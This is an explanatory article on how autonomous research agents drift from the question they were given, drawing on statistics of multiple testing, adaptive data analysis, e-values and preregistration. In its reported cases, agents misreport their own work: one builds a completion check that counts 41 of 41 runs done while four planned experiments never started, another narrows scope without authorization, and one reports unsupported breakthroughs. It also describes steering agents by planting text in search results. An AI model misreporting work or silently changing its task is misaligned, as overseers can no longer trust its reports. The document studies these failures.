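# Data-dependent planning and drift from the original question in autonomous research agents

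## How a research agent chooses its next question

An autonomous research agent is a language model with tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code, that plans and carries out an investigation over many steps without a person choosing each step. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion, that the system rather than a human selects the next action. Some of these agents run experiments or analyse data sets. Others, called deep research agents, search for documents, read them and write a report with citations. The commercial ones, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, can visit hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

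The idea is older than language models. A line of laboratory robots that began in yeast genetics two decades ago cycled from hypothesis to experiment to interpretation and back. The robots logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form so that anyone could audit a claim. Today's agents work on a wider range of problems but leave less orderly records. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

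After each result, an autonomous research agent must decide what to ask next. In data-dependent planning, it bases that decision on the results it has already seen. This lets the agent follow the evidence, but it also lets the work move away from the original question, meaning the question the agent received, as the person who asked it intended it. Drift is a change to that question that the person did not approve and the agent does not disclose in its report.

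### One pass through the loop

Suppose a school district gives an agent its pupil records and asks whether its tutoring programme raises test scores. The agent plans its work by breaking the question into smaller ones (which pupils took part, how they differed beforehand from those who did not, which tests both groups sat), then writes code to compare the scores. It finds almost no difference. The programme might work only for some pupils, so the agent splits the data by school year and then by sex, but again finds little. It then turns to the attendance records in the same file, because pupils who attend more often should learn more. Among girls, participants missed fewer days than non-participants, and the difference is statistically significant, meaning that if the programme had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. The agent stops there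 and writes a report titled "Tutoring programme improves attendance among girls".

The district asked about test scores. The investigation drifted from that question even though each step followed sensibly from the one before, and it is hard to identify where it went wrong.

Luo and colleagues divide the work of a deep research agent into planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation. The planner splits the question, writes search queries and, after each batch of reading, decides whether to follow up on a finding, switch perspective, examine a particular source or stop. One session can involve tens to hundreds of rounds of retrieval. Another survey, *Deep Research* (2025), treats the development of questions as a separate stage after planning. Luo and colleagues include it in planning, which is more useful for studying drift because the plan changes in practice when the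 agent writes its next query, even if the written plan stays the same.

Agents that run experiments work in nested loops. *EvoMaster* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework with two. In the inner loop, the agent reasons, acts and observes within a single experiment. In the outer loop, which runs across experiments, it forms a hypothesis, executes one or more runs, and keeps, rejects or revises its candidates before forming the next hypothesis. It finalizes an answer when it reaches the objective or a stopping condition. The logged sequence of queries, tool calls, results and decisions is the agent's trajectory.

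An agent's decision to stop can depend on the data as much as any of its other choices. The tutoring agent stopped once it had a positive finding to write up. If the first comparison had shown a difference in scores, it would probably have stopped without opening the attendance records.

### Fixed plans and plans that change

Developers can take much of this choice away from the agent by using a static workflow, in which they set the sequence of subtasks beforehand. In a dynamic workflow, the agent rearranges its tasks as feedback comes in. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses this distinction to classify the field, and *A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent* (2025) presents a static system. The documentation for Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes an option to have the agent first return a proposed plan, which the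 user can change or approve. The user approves the plan before the search begins, so the approval cannot cover anything the results later suggest.

The case for letting a plan change is that the agent makes its first plan when it knows least. If half of the tutored pupils never sat the second test, an agent on a fixed plan would still compare scores, even though the comparison would leave those pupils out. Even Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), who argue for fixing analysis plans in advance in *The Preregistration Revolution*, say that science often advances when a study finds an inexplicable pattern that leads to a new direction of research. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the related point that nobody can write down a single correct training reward at the outset, because the right objective for an investigation changes as information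 comes in.

Agents also revise too little. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, evaluated three models in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains and labelled the steps of their reasoning. The agent gathered evidence but did not use it in 68% of traces, and it revised a belief because a result had refuted it in only 26%. The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS) are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the fault persists. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a test in which agents saw each problem with its evidence intact, with the evidence for the expected answer removed, and with that evidence reversed. When the evidence was removed, answers from the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents noticed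 that the evidence was missing but often kept the answer. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but most of the runs that kept the answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict.

An agent that holds to its plan may therefore be disciplined, or it may simply not be responding to its results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose to separate two jobs that most designs mix. A fast routine keeps the agent on its current goal, for instance by putting the original task back into its context at intervals. A slower routine revises the goal when corrections keep failing, and can refer the matter to a person. Merging the two, they argue, leads either to rigidity or to uncontrolled drift. The argument comes by analogy from control theory and still needs experimental support. Putting the task back into the context is an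 example of an anchoring defense, a measure that ties the agent's later choices to the original question or plan. (The name has nothing to do with the psychological bias called anchoring.)

### The vocabulary of human research

Most of the terms for these problems come from psychology and statistics, where people had long been making the same choices by hand. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, wrote of researcher degrees of freedom, the choices left open in a study that can each change its result, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. They looked at how psychologists handled implausibly fast reaction times in roughly 30 articles from one journal. Some dropped responses under 100 milliseconds, others under 150, 200 or 300, and others used percentages or standard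 deviations. None of these rules is plainly wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the better result. Simmons and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity and the wish for a significant finding, and explicitly not to malice. A specification is one complete set of such choices, which yields one estimate. An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate.

P-hacking is trying analyses until one gives the wanted statistical result, and then reporting that one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recount how they coined the term. They had already demonstrated how well the practice works by using real data from 20 students and legitimate statistical methods to reach the impossible conclusion that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

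A researcher can run into the same trouble with a single test. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write T(y; φ) for a test T on data y, with the analytic choices φ fixed beforehand. Someone who goes fishing computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that researchers mostly do something else, T(y; φ(y)). They run one test but choose it partly by looking at the data, and with other data they would have chosen another test that seemed just as reasonable. The forking paths are all the analyses they would have run if the data had been different. Suppose the tutoring agent had drawn one chart, noticed the girls' attendance and tested only that. Its trajectory would contain one test, and no trace of the tests it would have run on boys or on younger pupils if the chart had looked different. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing"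 and "p-hacking" because they suggest a deliberate search, and researchers who know they made no such search conclude that the problem is not theirs.

HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", happens in the write-up. Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) defined it as presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come before them. FORRT's glossary entry *HARKing* gives an example close to the tutoring case, in which a researcher analyses subgroups, finds an effect in one, and writes an introduction with a hypothesis to match.

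The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record and date the question, hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. Nosek and colleagues recommend it but conceded that experimental evidence of its benefits was still insufficient. Preregistration lets readers distinguish planned analyses from unplanned ones, which, as Simmons and colleagues stress, are still allowed.

The distinction between confirmatory and exploratory work serves the same purpose. Confirmatory work tests a hypothesis on data that played no part in forming it, while exploratory work uses data to form hypotheses. Neither is better science. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* points out that many important discoveries began as an unexpected pattern in an exploratory analysis. According to *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory in modern psychological research*,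 writers often conflate whether the hypothesis came first with whether the researchers had planned the analysis. An agent can easily meet one condition without the other, for example by starting with a firm hypothesis from its user and then improvising every step of the analysis.

### Two separate faults

The tutoring report has two things wrong with it, and it is easy to take them for one.

The first problem is statistical. A 5% significance threshold limits the chance of a false positive, a finding of an effect where none exists, to at most one in twenty, but only if the data did not influence the choice of test. The tutoring agent tried several groups and outcomes and reported the one that came out significant, so its real false-positive rate was higher than 5%. Simmons and colleagues found by simulation that such flexibility can raise the rate dramatically.

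The other fault is that the report estimates the effect of tutoring on attendance among girls, when the district asked for its effect on test scores. Even if that estimate were sound, the district would still not know how tutoring affects test scores.

Either fault can occur without the other. If the agent had kept to test scores but tried five ways of handling missing marks and reported only the one that gave a significant result, it would have answered the right question with too much confidence. Alternatively, the agent might have swapped test scores for attendance before opening any outcome data, because the attendance records were easier to merge, and then written down one test and run it. The error rate would be as stated, but the report would be no use to a district that wanted to know about scores. The two faults therefore need different remedies. Correcting for the number of tests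 would make the finding about girls' attendance more trustworthy, but it would not make that finding more relevant to the district's question.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine frontier agents 15 unpublished research directions, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories. One agent, running Claude Fable 5, lost part of its planned scope. It planned to evaluate four families of functions at two settings each, but its list of experiments to launch included them at only one. The agent then built its completion check from that same list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned experiments had never started. The omission came from the faulty list, not from pursuit of a statistically significant result.

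The statistical fault applies more loosely to deep research agents, because an agent that only reads and writes often computes no p-value. It can still collect sources that suit a thesis it formed along the way, but there is no stated error rate to compare with the true one. The question can change just as it does in data analysis.

### When a change of question is legitimate

An agent is often right to revise its question, so a changed question is not in itself a fault. The change is drift if the agent neither discloses it nor gets approval from the person who asked. Disclosure matters first, so the report should state the original question, what replaced it, and why. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a researcher who plans to observe 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep. If she reports the changes and her reasons, readers can judge how much the changes matter,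 which they could not do if she had never recorded a plan. Separately, the person who asked may approve the new question, ideally before the agent spends effort on it.

It also matters whether the new question is still relevant to the original one. Attendance may well bear on test scores, so if tutored girls come to school more often, the district has learned something about one way tutoring might eventually help. The agent could properly have reported this below an opening line saying that scores showed no detectable change. But with the title the agent chose, the finding hides the answer the district asked for.

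Approval for a change of question does not lower the error rate. If the agent had written to the district halfway through, and the district had agreed to switch to girls' attendance, there would be no drift, but the agent would still have chosen the test based on the data.

An agent that discloses a change to its task without getting approval is a middle case. Another agent in the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, running GPT-5.6 Sol, acknowledged that its new method missed the efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test transfer. It then wrote the paper around those results and reported the limitations. This is not drift as defined here, because the agent reported the shortfall in the paper, but the scientist who set the task still did not get what it required. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 trajectories by hand and found 21 in which the agent had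 substituted fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective without authorization, though they add that such changes can be reasonable in research. They classified these changes only by whether they were authorized, so the 21 may include some that were disclosed in the papers. The figure is therefore better read as an upper bound on this form of drift in the sample than as a rate.

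### Who can steer the choice

Manipulation means steering the agent's choices towards a preferred conclusion, and it can come from the user, from someone who writes a source, or from the agent itself. A district official using the agent might steer it by asking for "evidence that the programme works", or by sending back every report until one is favourable. Someone who writes a source can steer the agent without having access to it. Luo and colleagues observe that what an agent has read shapes its later queries, so anyone who can place text in its search results, by publishing a page or editing a forum comment, has some influence over the direction of the research. For example, a tutoring company could publish pages that treat attendance as the accepted measure of success. Security researchers have paid little attention to this route. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded, only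 26.5% involve the planning stage.

Steering by the agent itself is harder to identify. A language model can steer research without preferring a conclusion in any fuller sense, as long as its choices lean consistently one way, and there are signs that they can. *Agon* (2026), which describes a large automated research system, says that the system reported breakthroughs its evidence did not support. In one case, it treated a quick trial run of five episodes as a finished result.

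The same account describes drift that no one directed. One agent reviewed research ideas and criticized them cautiously. Another accepted the criticism without checking it, and even changed an idea to avoid a conflict that did not exist. After several rounds, the idea had become a safe, uninteresting proposal for a benchmark.

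## What probability theory says about questions chosen after seeing the data

The tutoring report has two faults, and the statistical one has a well-developed theory. Statisticians start with a null hypothesis, a claim that there is nothing to find, such as "tutoring has no effect on any pupil's score". They then calculate how often a given procedure would report an effect when the null is true. This calculation is easy for a fixed list of tests but harder when the agent's choices depend on its results.

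### Many tests

Suppose tutoring does nothing. One test at significance level α, usually 0.05, then gives a false positive with probability α and a correct negative result with probability 1 − α. If an agent runs k independent tests, the chance that all of them are negative is (1 − α)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. With α = 0.05, this is 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20.

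Specifications run on the same data are rarely independent. Two regressions of test scores on tutoring that differ only in whether they control for age use the same pupils and scores, so usually either both will be significant or neither will. If ten specifications always agreed, they would amount to one test, and the false-positive rate would stay at 5%. Most real sets fall between 5% and 40%. For two-sided tests (which count a gap in either direction) on normally distributed estimates, no pattern of correlation gives a higher rate than independence. Other kinds of test can exceed that rate, but k tests at level α can never exceed k × α. Testing each of k hypotheses at level α/k is therefore always safe, though often too strict.

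This correction requires a value for k. An agent's trajectory seems to supply one, because the log lists every test the agent ran.

### One test is enough

The number in the log would be correct if the agent had listed its tests before seeing the data. If it chose them afterward, the log leaves out the tests it would have run had the data been different, which Gelman and Loken describe as forking paths.

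Suppose the tutoring agent splits the pupils into two equal groups, girls and boys, and charts the gap in scores between tutored and untutored pupils in each. It then tests only the group with the larger gap, in whichever direction that gap runs. This one test comes out significant whenever at least one of the two gaps passes the threshold. The groups share no pupils, so the gaps are independent, and if tutoring does nothing, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, nearly double the stated 5%. An agent that picks the most striking of eight groups (two sexes in each of four school years) has a false-positive rate of 34%, also from one test.

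Suppose instead that the agent leans towards a conclusion and tests only the group in which tutoring looks most helpful. The overall false positive rate is then exactly 5%, so checking that rate alone would reveal no problem. But if the group had been chosen before seeing the data, a two-sided test would divide that 5% equally between "tutoring helps" and "tutoring harms". When the agent picks the group this way, the split is 4.94% to 0.06%, so almost every false positive favours the programme.

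An agent can make these choices without being aware of them. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a short mathematics test whose problems are framed around either health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. Each analysis follows reasonably from the theory, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. Language models easily produce such explanations.

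Tests that nobody ran can make a reported p-value wrong. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives the example of Bob, a data scientist who plans to collect 10,000 observations, collects them all, and gets a p-value of 0.04. His boss learns that he looked at the data halfway through and asks what he would have done if the first 5,000 observations had been extremely lopsided. Bob says he would have stopped. His p-value is therefore wrong, even though the data were not lopsided and he did not stop. This may seem unfair, but Gelman and Loken accept it as a consequence of using p-values at all, since a p-value is a probability over data sets that might have occurred. They add that the problem shrinks when effects are large and measurements are precise.

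Which tests human researchers would have run on different data is mostly guesswork, but an agent can be run again on such data. If the district had assigned tutoring at random, a developer could shuffle the "tutored" labels among the pupils, which makes the null hypothesis true by construction, and give the agent the shuffled file with the same instructions. The share of such runs that end in a significant finding estimates the agent's actual false-positive rate, including the effect of forking paths. A useful estimate would take hundreds of runs, which is feasible for a short investigation but takes a lot of compute for a long one.

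### Repeated looks at growing data

An agent that runs its own experiments can also decide when it has enough data. Suppose it compares two training methods over five random seeds, finds p = 0.09, and runs five more. This is optional stopping, and it gives the agent another chance at a false positive. Each look at the data includes all the earlier data, so the results are correlated and the error rate rises more slowly than it would with independent tests. The table gives the chance of at least one false positive when each look is tested at the 5% level, assuming equal batches of normally distributed data.

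| Number of tests or looks | Independent tests | Looks at one growing sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |

The values in the right-hand column can get arbitrarily close to 100%. Ramdas and Wang point out that with ordinary tests, such as the t-test, a researcher who is willing to keep collecting data indefinitely is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true.

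The remedy is to use a threshold that accounts for repeated checks of the data. An analyst who does this can use much less data than a test with a fixed sample size would need. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with the false positive and false negative rates both held to 5%. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. Abraham Wald's sequential test, devised in the 1940s, checks the evidence after every toss and needs about 139 on average.

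### Reusing held-back data

The simplest protection against a choice made after seeing the data is to test it on other data. The district could set aside the data for a random half of its pupils, let the agent explore the rest without restriction, and allow one test on the held-back half. That test has its stated error rate whatever the agent did before. The drawback is that halving the sample makes the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) about 41% larger.

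A holdout set gives this protection only once. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 variables of pure noise and a yes/no label unrelated to any of them, then divided the records into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 each. A simulated analyst kept only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 that were strongest in the training set into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the holdout. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst had already used the holdout to choose the variables, so it was no longer a fair test of the result. Cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data used as the test, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have chosen variables and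 tested the classifier on the same records.

Their remedy is Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training value, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they disagree, it returns the holdout value with noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. It can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the holdout, provided that only a limited number of them produce disagreements. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that this limit grows with the square of the holdout's size.

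This works because the analyst learns so little. Dwork and colleagues also prove a cruder result that illustrates the principle. If everything the agent has learned from a data set fits into k bits, it could have learned at most 2ᵏ different things, and so could have chosen at most 2ᵏ analyses. An error that would have had probability β for an analysis fixed in advance then has probability at most 2ᵏβ. Ten yes/no answers from the held-back pupils give 1,024 forking paths, so to be sure of a 5% error rate in the worst case, the agent would have to run its next test at a level of about 0.00005. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews many such results and likewise concludes that limiting the information that passes from early stages of an analysis limits the bias in later ones.

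Later work relaxed the terms. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) treats questions that each use only a small random part of the data. With 10,000 records, ten records per question and yes/no answers, an analyst can ask roughly 500 questions, each chosen in light of the last, before the bias from choosing adaptively outgrows the error that any sample of that kind has anyway. (The figure leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.)

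*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) points out that AI agents work in the very way this theory shows to be risky, and can overfit even if each step looks sound. In practice, Thresholdout also requires the developer to keep the held-back records where the agent cannot open them, since an agent with a command line and the file path could bypass it.

### How far selection can bias an estimate

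An error rate describes how often a yes/no decision is wrong, but the district would also want to know how much the agent's choices might have exaggerated the size of an effect. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound on this exaggeration that holds for any way of choosing.

Suppose the agent could report any of m estimates, φ₁ to φₘ, whose true values are μ₁ to μₘ. It looks at the data and reports the one numbered T. The bias is the average of φ_T − μ_T over repetitions of the whole study, including the choice. Russo and Zou prove that the size of this bias is at most

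σ√(2I)

where σ measures the noise in each estimate (for a normally distributed estimate, it is the standard error) and I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here it is zero if the agent would have made the same choice whatever the noise in the data, and it grows as the choice follows the noise more closely.

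If the agent has 100 specifications to choose from, I is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, because a choice among 100 options cannot contain more information than that. The bias is therefore at most σ√(2 × 4.6), or about 3.0 standard errors. If tutoring does nothing and each specification estimates its effect with a standard error of one mark, an agent that always reports the most favourable estimate could overstate the benefit by up to three marks on average. If the 100 estimates are independent, the average overstatement is 2.5 marks, which exceeds the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors even though tutoring has no effect. The bias would be smaller if the specifications were correlated. The bound is also looser for short lists. For the better of two groups, the bound is 1.18 standard errors, while the actual bias is 0.56.

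The bound grows slowly with the number of options because it depends on the square root of that number's logarithm. Russo and Zou compare two analysts who look for genes linked to weight loss. Alice decides in advance which of three weight changes to study and reports the strongest correlation among 2,000 genes. Bob first plots average gene activity over time, picks a weight change on that basis, drops the half of the genes that are barely active, and then looks for the strongest correlation. Bob had 6,000 possible correlations to Alice's 2,000, which raises the bound only from 3.9σ to 4.2σ, even though his method looks far more suspect. Most of the risk in both analyses comes from the last step, choosing the largest correlation.

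This suggests that the number of decisions in a research agent's trajectory is a poor guide to the bias. An agent that makes fifty choices for reasons that have little to do with the noise in the final estimate can introduce less bias than one that makes a single choice by sorting a results table. Picking at random among the ten best of 100 specifications, instead of taking the best, lowers the bound on the bias from 3.0 to 2.1 standard errors.

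The bound also shows that choosing a question after seeing the data sometimes causes little or no bias. If the agent explores data from half the pupils and estimates the effect from the other half, I is zero and so is the bias. The halves have to be independent, which may mean assigning whole schools to one half or the other rather than splitting the pupils within each school. The bias is also close to zero when one real effect is so much larger than the rest that the agent would pick it in almost any sample, because the choice barely depends on noise.

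A corrected p-value requires more than a limit on average bias. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows how to obtain one from a limit on the mutual information I. Finding I for a real agent is harder. The upper bound ln m assumes a complete list of everything the agent might have reported, and it is unclear where that list would end for an agent that writes its own code.

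### E-values

The methods described so far either limit what the agent learns from the data or apply a statistical correction for what it has learned. E-values let an agent see every earlier result in full and use those results to choose its next test, as long as that test uses new data.

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis, with larger values indicating stronger evidence. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. These two properties mean that, under a true null, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, so rejecting the null when the e-value is at least 20 gives a false-positive rate of at most 5%. In general, a threshold of 1/α keeps the false-positive rate at or below α.

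Ramdas and Wang explain e-values as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null. Suppose the district had formed pairs of similar pupils and tossed a coin to decide which pupil in each pair received tutoring. If tutoring has no effect on anyone, the tutored pupil is as likely as the other to score higher (ignoring ties). The agent starts with £1 and bets part of its money on the tutored pupil in each pair in turn. Its money is multiplied by 1.2 if the tutored pupil scored higher and by 0.8 if not. Under the null, the average factor is (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, so each factor is an e-value, and the agent's money is the product of these factors.

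The agent can also choose each bet after seeing how the earlier ones turned out. It might switch to pairs of girls, use the reading test instead of mathematics, or raise its stake so that the factors become 1.4 and 0.6. None of this helps it if the null hypothesis is true. Let Mₜ be the product after t steps and eₜ the factor at step t. Given the results of the first t − 1 steps, the average of Mₜ is Mₜ₋₁ times the average of eₜ. That average of eₜ is at most 1, so the product is not expected to grow at any step, whatever rule the agent uses to pick its bets.

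It follows that, under the null, the agent also cannot profit on average by choosing when to stop. Suppose it stops as soon as the product reaches 1/α, if that ever happens. Its average holding when it stops is still at most 1, and it holds at least 1/α in every run that reaches the threshold, so the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality. With α = 0.05, a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20.

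The same property lets researchers add experiments after a study has ended. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that researchers can multiply the e-value of a later experiment by that of an earlier one. They can do this even if they ran the later experiment only because the earlier result looked promising, a situation that causes problems for combining p-values.

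This freedom makes the test somewhat less sensitive. If the tutored pupil scores higher in 60 of 100 pairs, the product is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, well short of 20. An ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 100 pairs would give p = 0.03 and reject the null. The loss is greater when an agent converts p-values to e-values. A standard conversion is e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1 and fixed beforehand. With κ = ½, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and the agent would need four such results in a row to pass 20.

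*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares e-values with conventional methods in simulated trials. Conventional methods with a few planned looks detected real effects more often than e-values did, but e-values detected them more often under continuous monitoring. An agent that checks after every run is closer to continuous monitoring. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to recover some of the sensitivity that e-values lose. It replaces Ville's inequality with an exact equation, which permits a threshold below 1/α when the analyst fixes a maximum number of steps and can compute the equation's terms.

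### The conditions

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, an agent that designs its own experiments and multiplies e-values across them. The paper states what the guarantee requires, and agents can easily break each requirement.

Each e-value must average at most 1 under its null given everything the agent has already seen, so in practice the agent has to choose each test before it looks at the data for that test. Suppose a test yields an e-value of 5 with probability one in five and otherwise 0, and the agent reruns it on the same pupils with a trivial change that doesn't affect the result. The product is 25 whenever the first result was 5, so the agent rejects a true null 20% of the time. Averaging the two values instead gives 5, which is below the threshold. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter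 Selection* (2026) explains that an average of e-values for the same null remains valid however dependent they are. Averaging therefore suits several specifications run on one data set, provided the agent fixed the list in advance.

The data must also be new to the language model. Huang and colleagues assume that their agents' training was independent of the data they test. This assumption probably fails for well-known public data sets. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the file they were given.

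The product has to include the losing bets. If an agent dropped every pair in which the untutored pupil did better, its product would pass 20 after 17 wins, which would take about 34 pairs under a true null. The district official who sends back each report until one is favourable also drops losing bets, a whole run at a time, if every new run starts again from £1. With an error rate of 5% per run, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs gives a false positive can be 64%.

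The remaining condition concerns the question. Huang and colleagues require that if the original null is true, the null of every sub-test is also true. Otherwise, a large product may be evidence against something other than the original null.

### When a test no longer follows from the question

Suppose tutoring has no effect on anyone's score but improves attendance, so that the tutored girl attends more often in 60% of pairs. The agent tests scores for a while, finds no evidence of an effect, then switches to attendance among girls and keeps betting in the same way. This sub-test breaks the condition because "tutoring has no effect on scores" does not imply "tutoring has no effect on attendance". The average factor per pair is now 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, and the product tends to grow.

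Ramdas and Wang simulated a coin with the same 60% chance and the same factors, so their results show the size of the error. Their product reached 20 before it fell to 0.05 in 96% of runs, after 139 tosses on average. Suppose the agent's product was near 1 when the agent switched to attendance. If the agent reported the final product as evidence about scores, it would reject a true null about 96% of the time, even though the procedure's nominal error rate is 5% and the arithmetic is correct. The agent may properly reject only the joint claim that tutoring affects neither scores nor attendance, and that claim is false.

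Changing the group can also break the condition, though less conspicuously than changing the outcome. Suppose the district's null is that tutoring makes no difference on average. If tutoring raised girls' scores by two marks and lowered boys' by two, that null would be true. A test on girls alone would correctly find an effect, but this would not be evidence against the district's null. The stricter null that tutoring has no effect on any pupil does imply that it has no effect on girls, so the same finding would be evidence against it. Whether the agent may look at girls separately therefore depends on which null the district meant, and a request in ordinary language often doesn't specify which.

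The design of the study matters in the same way. If parents chose tutoring for their children, instead of the district assigning it by coin toss, tutored pupils might score higher because of their parents' ambition. The groups' scores could then differ even if tutoring had no effect, so a valid e-value against "no difference" would not count as evidence against "no effect".

The two faults of the tutoring report can be written as one sum. Let μ* be the quantity that the district asked about, and keep φ_T for the agent's estimate and μ_T for the true value of whatever it chose to estimate. Then

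φ_T − μ* = (φ_T − μ_T) + (μ_T − μ*).

The first bracket is the error in the estimate as an answer to the agent's own question, and all the theory above concerns this error. Corrections for multiple tests and e-values control how often chance error is mistaken for a discovery, held-back data removes the bias from selection, and Russo and Zou's bound limits that bias where it remains. The second bracket is the difference between the answer to the agent's question and the answer to the district's. In the case where tutoring helps girls by two marks, harms boys by two and makes no difference on average, the second bracket is two marks for an agent that reports the effect on girls. Fresh data and a larger sample would shrink the first bracket towards zero but leave the second unchanged. For attendance, the second bracket can't be calculated, because one quantity is in days and the other in marks.

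The theory applies only partly to literature searches. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the documents that an agent chooses to read as another sample biased by adaptive selection, but its method for measuring the bias requires fixing the claim under investigation and the pool of documents in advance.

A developer who uses these tools can therefore promise a known error rate for the hypothesis the agent ends up testing. The formulas don't account for what the district meant by its question, so they can't determine whether the district would accept that hypothesis as its own.

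## What preregistration has done for human research

Preregistration is meant to address both faults in the tutoring report, because a dated plan records both the test and the question. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have used preregistration long enough to show how well this works in practice.

Preregistration means different things in medicine, psychology and economics. Medical researchers enter a trial and its outcomes in a public registry. Psychologists usually expect an analysis plan as well. Economists treat the two separately. A researcher who registers a trial with the American Economic Association may attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses and how the researcher will test them, and about half do. Nobody has randomly assigned scientists to preregister or not, so the evidence on the effects of preregistration comes from simulations and from comparing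 studies that also differ in other ways.

### Effects on published results

Simmons and colleagues simulated data with no real effect and gave an imaginary researcher four common freedoms: to choose between two outcome measures, to add participants if the first result was not significant, to control for gender, and to drop one of three experimental conditions. Each freedom alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%. The 61% figure assumes a researcher who tries every combination and reports whichever gives a significant result, and the simulation did not measure how many researchers do this.

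*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined how trial results changed around the time registration was introduced. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

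In 12 of the 25 later trials, however, a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome improved significantly. If the researchers could have picked their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in almost half of the trials, not far from the earlier rate. The tutoring agent made the same kind of switch when it moved from test scores to attendance.

Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show cause. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over time. They could rule out a move to tougher comparisons, since roughly 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated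 most of the earlier ones. In addition, "registered" here means only that a trial was registered before publication. According to the start dates in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their researchers may well have begun collecting data before they could register.

A broader look at medicine found no such shift. Fang and Humphreys (2015) compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration, and found no evidence of a change near the usual cut-offs. Their study is unpublished; Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*

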